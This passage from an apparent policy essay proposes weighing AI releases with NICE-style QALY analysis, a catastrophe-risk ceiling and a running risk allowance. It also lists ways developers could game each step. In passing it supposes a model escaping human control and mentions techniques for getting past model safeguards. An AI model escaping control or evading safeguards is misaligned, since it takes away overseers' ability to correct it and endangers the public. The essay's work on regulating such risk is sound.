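Now take an app that lets drivers order their shopping by voice. It saves millions of people a little trouble, worth 1,000 QALYs a year in total, but it distracts some drivers, and the pedestrians and cyclists they injure lose 700 QALYs. The figures are the same as before, but the drivers have no serious need, so the app fails.

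| Benefit minus harm, in QALYs a year | No weights | Harm weight only | Both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure program | +300 | −50 | +150 |
| Shopping app | +300 | −50 | −50 |

Both products do more good than harm before weighting. Blocking the app therefore deprives the public of 300 QALYs a year, and a regulator would have to defend that loss by arguing that pedestrians shouldn't be harmed for drivers' convenience. I find that argument persuasive, but someone who counts every QALY equally would release the app.

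Both verdicts also depend heavily on the weights:

| Harm weight | Weighted harm | Need weight of 1 | Need weight of 1.2 | Need weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.25 | 875 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.5 | 1,050 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1.75 | 1,225 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 2.5 | 1,750 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A need weight of 1.2 leads to different decisions on the two products only if the harm weight is between about 1.43 and 1.71. Both pass below that range and both fail above it. NICE's lower weight would therefore change few decisions about AI, mostly ones that were already close.

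Errors in the estimates matter as much. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method from climate planning called robust decision making, in which analysts test a choice against many plausible futures instead of one best guess. Suppose the true benefit and harm could each be 20% below the estimate, equal to it, or 20% above it, which makes nine combinations. With the original weights, the heart failure program passes in six and the shopping app in three. A regulator could reasonably give the heart failure program temporary approval while it collects better data.

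Ziosi and colleagues also warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. That is a good reason to limit the comparison to harms that analysts can measure reasonably well, such as delayed ambulances and road injuries.

### A general-purpose model

A general-purpose model produces 50,000 QALYs of benefit a year and causes 10,000 QALYs of everyday harm to people who don't use it. It also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause the catastrophe.

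A one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths a year, or 3,000 QALYs. The total expected harm is therefore 13,000 QALYs, which the harm weight raises to 19,500. The model's benefit is 50,000 QALYs, so it easily passes the comparison. But its chance of catastrophe is a hundred times the ceiling, so it can't be released to everyone.

Only the ceiling blocks this model, since no plausible change to the weights would make it fail the comparison. The harm weight would have to rise above 3.8, or each death would have to count as a loss of more than 233 QALYs, which is longer than anyone lives. With the original weights, the model would pass the comparison until its yearly chance of killing a million people reached about one in 1,300.

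Once a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is below the ceiling, that risk hardly affects the comparison. A one in a million chance adds only 30 QALYs of expected harm, or 45 after weighting. The regulator can therefore settle most arguments about benefits and everyday harm without agreeing on the exact chance, as long as it is confident that the chance is below the ceiling.

### The same model for vetted users

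Suppose the developer offers the model only to vetted organisations. The benefit falls to 20,000 QALYs and the everyday harm to 2,000. The chance of catastrophe falls to one in two million, which is half an expected death a year, or 15 QALYs. The weighted harm is about 3,023 QALYs, so the model stays within the ceiling and passes the comparison.

Leaving the catastrophe aside, the general release would have produced a net benefit of 40,000 QALYs a year, and the vetted release produces 18,000. With the restriction, society gives up 22,000 QALYs to avoid 99.5 expected deaths, or about 221 QALYs for each one. That is more than seven times the 30 QALYs lost with each death in the comparison. The previous section's reasons for a ceiling have to justify giving up that much.

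The vetted release would pass the comparison with any harm weight up to 9.9, so the choice of weight barely matters. Its weak point is the estimated chance of catastrophe, which falls from one in 10,000 to one in two million only if vetting and security stop 99.5% of the people who would misuse the model. If they stop 99%, the chance is exactly at the ceiling, and if they stop 95%, it is five times the ceiling.

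This calculation also assumes that all the danger comes from misuse. If half of it came from the model escaping human control, vetting users would do little to reduce that half, so the chance of catastrophe would stay above one in 20,000, at least fifty times the ceiling.

The vetted release could fail if the regulator added a safety buffer of the kind that Caputo and colleagues recommend. Careful estimates of AI risk can differ tenfold, so a regulator might require an estimate of at most one in ten million, ten times lower than the ceiling. The release would then fail unless the developer could show that its safeguards stop 99.9% of misuse. It would also fail if the government chose a stricter ceiling. Britain's limit for large industrial accidents, extended in proportion, would allow an event with a million deaths only once in 100 million years, and the vetted release's risk is fifty times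 higher than that.

Because the estimate is fragile, the regulator could add an absolute requirement like the one for airliners. The developer would have to show that the model still couldn't help with a mass-casualty attack if its most important safeguard failed completely. For example, testers could log in with a stolen account and see whether the remaining filters stop them. Passing wouldn't prove that the chance is below one in a million, but failing would be a good reason to distrust an estimate that low.

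### The running total

The total allowance is five millionths, and the vetted release would use half a millionth. If other systems already used 4.8 millionths, the release would bring the total to 5.3 millionths and the regulator would have to refuse it. The developer could reduce the model's chance of catastrophe to one in five million, or wait for another company to withdraw a system.

The developer could also try to reduce risk elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. For example, a developer might pay for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which makes biological attacks harder whichever model the attackers use. Such an offset should count only towards the running total, because if it also counted towards the ceiling, a rich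 company could release a very dangerous model by funding enough offsets.

The regulator needs both the ceiling and the allowance. A single model with a chance of four in a million would fit within the allowance if no other model had used any of it, but would exceed the ceiling fourfold. *CENTRY* identifies the same problem within a single AI system, where one component can exceed its share of the risk and another's unused allowance can hide the excess.

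Expert forecasts suggest that current risks may be far above an allowance of five in a million. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions. Even then, the experts gave all 24 risks in the study more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave five of those risks more than a 10% chance. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, or 2,000 times the allowance.

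The comparison is rough, because the forecasts cover AI worldwide and include some disasters that kill far fewer than a million people. Even so, a government that adopted the rule would probably have to count only the risk that new releases add, and admit that it would never have approved the existing level of risk.

The regulator should also track the average need weight across its decisions. NICE does this with its severity weights, according to its *Board meeting* papers. If the running average falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row, NICE investigates to check that the severely ill aren't losing out under the new modifier. An AI regulator would have more reason to worry about a rising average, because that could mean developers were learning how to qualify for leniency.

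### Who would supply the figures

An AI regulator could divide this work as NICE does and adopt the same rules for handling evidence. The company submits its evidence, an outside team called the external assessment group critiques it, and the committee decides. The outside team can amend the company's economic model, but the company can't add evidence during the review unless NICE asks for it or agrees in advance. If the submission is still inadequate after reasonable requests for clarification, NICE can end the appraisal without recommending the drug.

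| Input | Who would supply it | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, total allowance and harm weight | The legislature, after public discussion | Voters |
| Need weights | NICE at first, then new research on public values | An independent committee |
| Benefits and everyday harm | The developer | An outside assessment team |
| The model's abilities and safeguards | The developer | Independent testers chosen by the regulator |
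| The number and skill of likely attackers | Government security agencies | Outside experts with security clearance |
| Risk from systems already released | The regulator | Public auditors |

Security agencies have to supply the figures on attackers because, as Caputo and colleagues note, governments are better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups. The developer's figures should be easier to obtain, since OpenAI already estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator could begin by asking for those estimates.

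*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who answered in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds them. They disagreed about how many tiers there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool, given how hard the risks are to estimate. Participants weren't asked directly whether thresholds were the right tool, so the survey may understate these doubts.

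The regulator should publish its results with and without weights, as NICE's committees do with net health benefit. It should also publish the range of estimates for the chance of catastrophe, the names of the organisations that made them, and the latest running total. When NICE issues guidance, it releases the company's submission, the outside team's report and its own replies to comments, with confidential information removed. The AI regulator would have to remove details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish the probability.

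Each decision should also include the conditions for reopening it. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold. One example is a new technique for getting past a model's safeguards, which could suddenly push a vetted release over the ceiling.

### How a developer could game each step

Schuett and colleagues found wide concern that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A developer could also get under the ceiling with honest estimates by dividing the risk into parts. If a model could cause the catastrophe in five ways, each with a chance of one in two million, each would pass on its own, but together they come to 2.5 in a million, so the ceiling has to apply to the sum.

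A ceiling that covered only events with at least a million deaths would also exempt a model with a one in 10,000 chance of killing 900,000 people. The limit should instead tighten gradually as the number of deaths rises, which would set it at one in 900,000 for this model. Similarly, a developer might release a model for a single month when its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 100,000, and claim that the chance for the year was only one in 1.2 million. The regulator should apply the ceiling to the yearly rate, however long the release lasts.

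The comparison is the easiest step to manipulate, because small changes can reverse a close result. The maker of the shopping app could merge it with the heart failure program. The combined product would pass, with a weighted benefit of 2,200 QALYs and a weighted harm of 2,100, and pedestrians would bear the risk of an app that had failed by itself. To prevent this, the regulator has to assess each use separately, as NICE does when a company extends a drug's licence to new patients.

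Alternatively, the app's maker could try to persuade the regulator that slightly more than 100 of the 700 QALYs of harm fell on people who had agreed to the risk. If it succeeded, those QALYs would lose their extra weight and the app would pass. The regulator should treat people as having consented only if they understood the danger and could easily have avoided it.

Developers could inflate their product's benefits by counting gains that users would have gotten from an existing tool. NICE prevents this by comparing every drug with current care. If an older program already gave heart failure patients 400 of the 1,000 QALYs, the new one should get credit for only 600. It would then fail even with a need weight of 1.7, unless it also eliminated the older program's false alarms.

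A company could exploit the running total by applying early for models it has no firm plans to release, which would leave less of the allowance for its rivals, so approvals should lapse if the developer doesn't use them within a few months. A company might also claim offset credit for DNA screening that a government was about to require anyway. The regulator should count only reductions that wouldn't have happened without the company's money, and should remove the credit if the screening stops.
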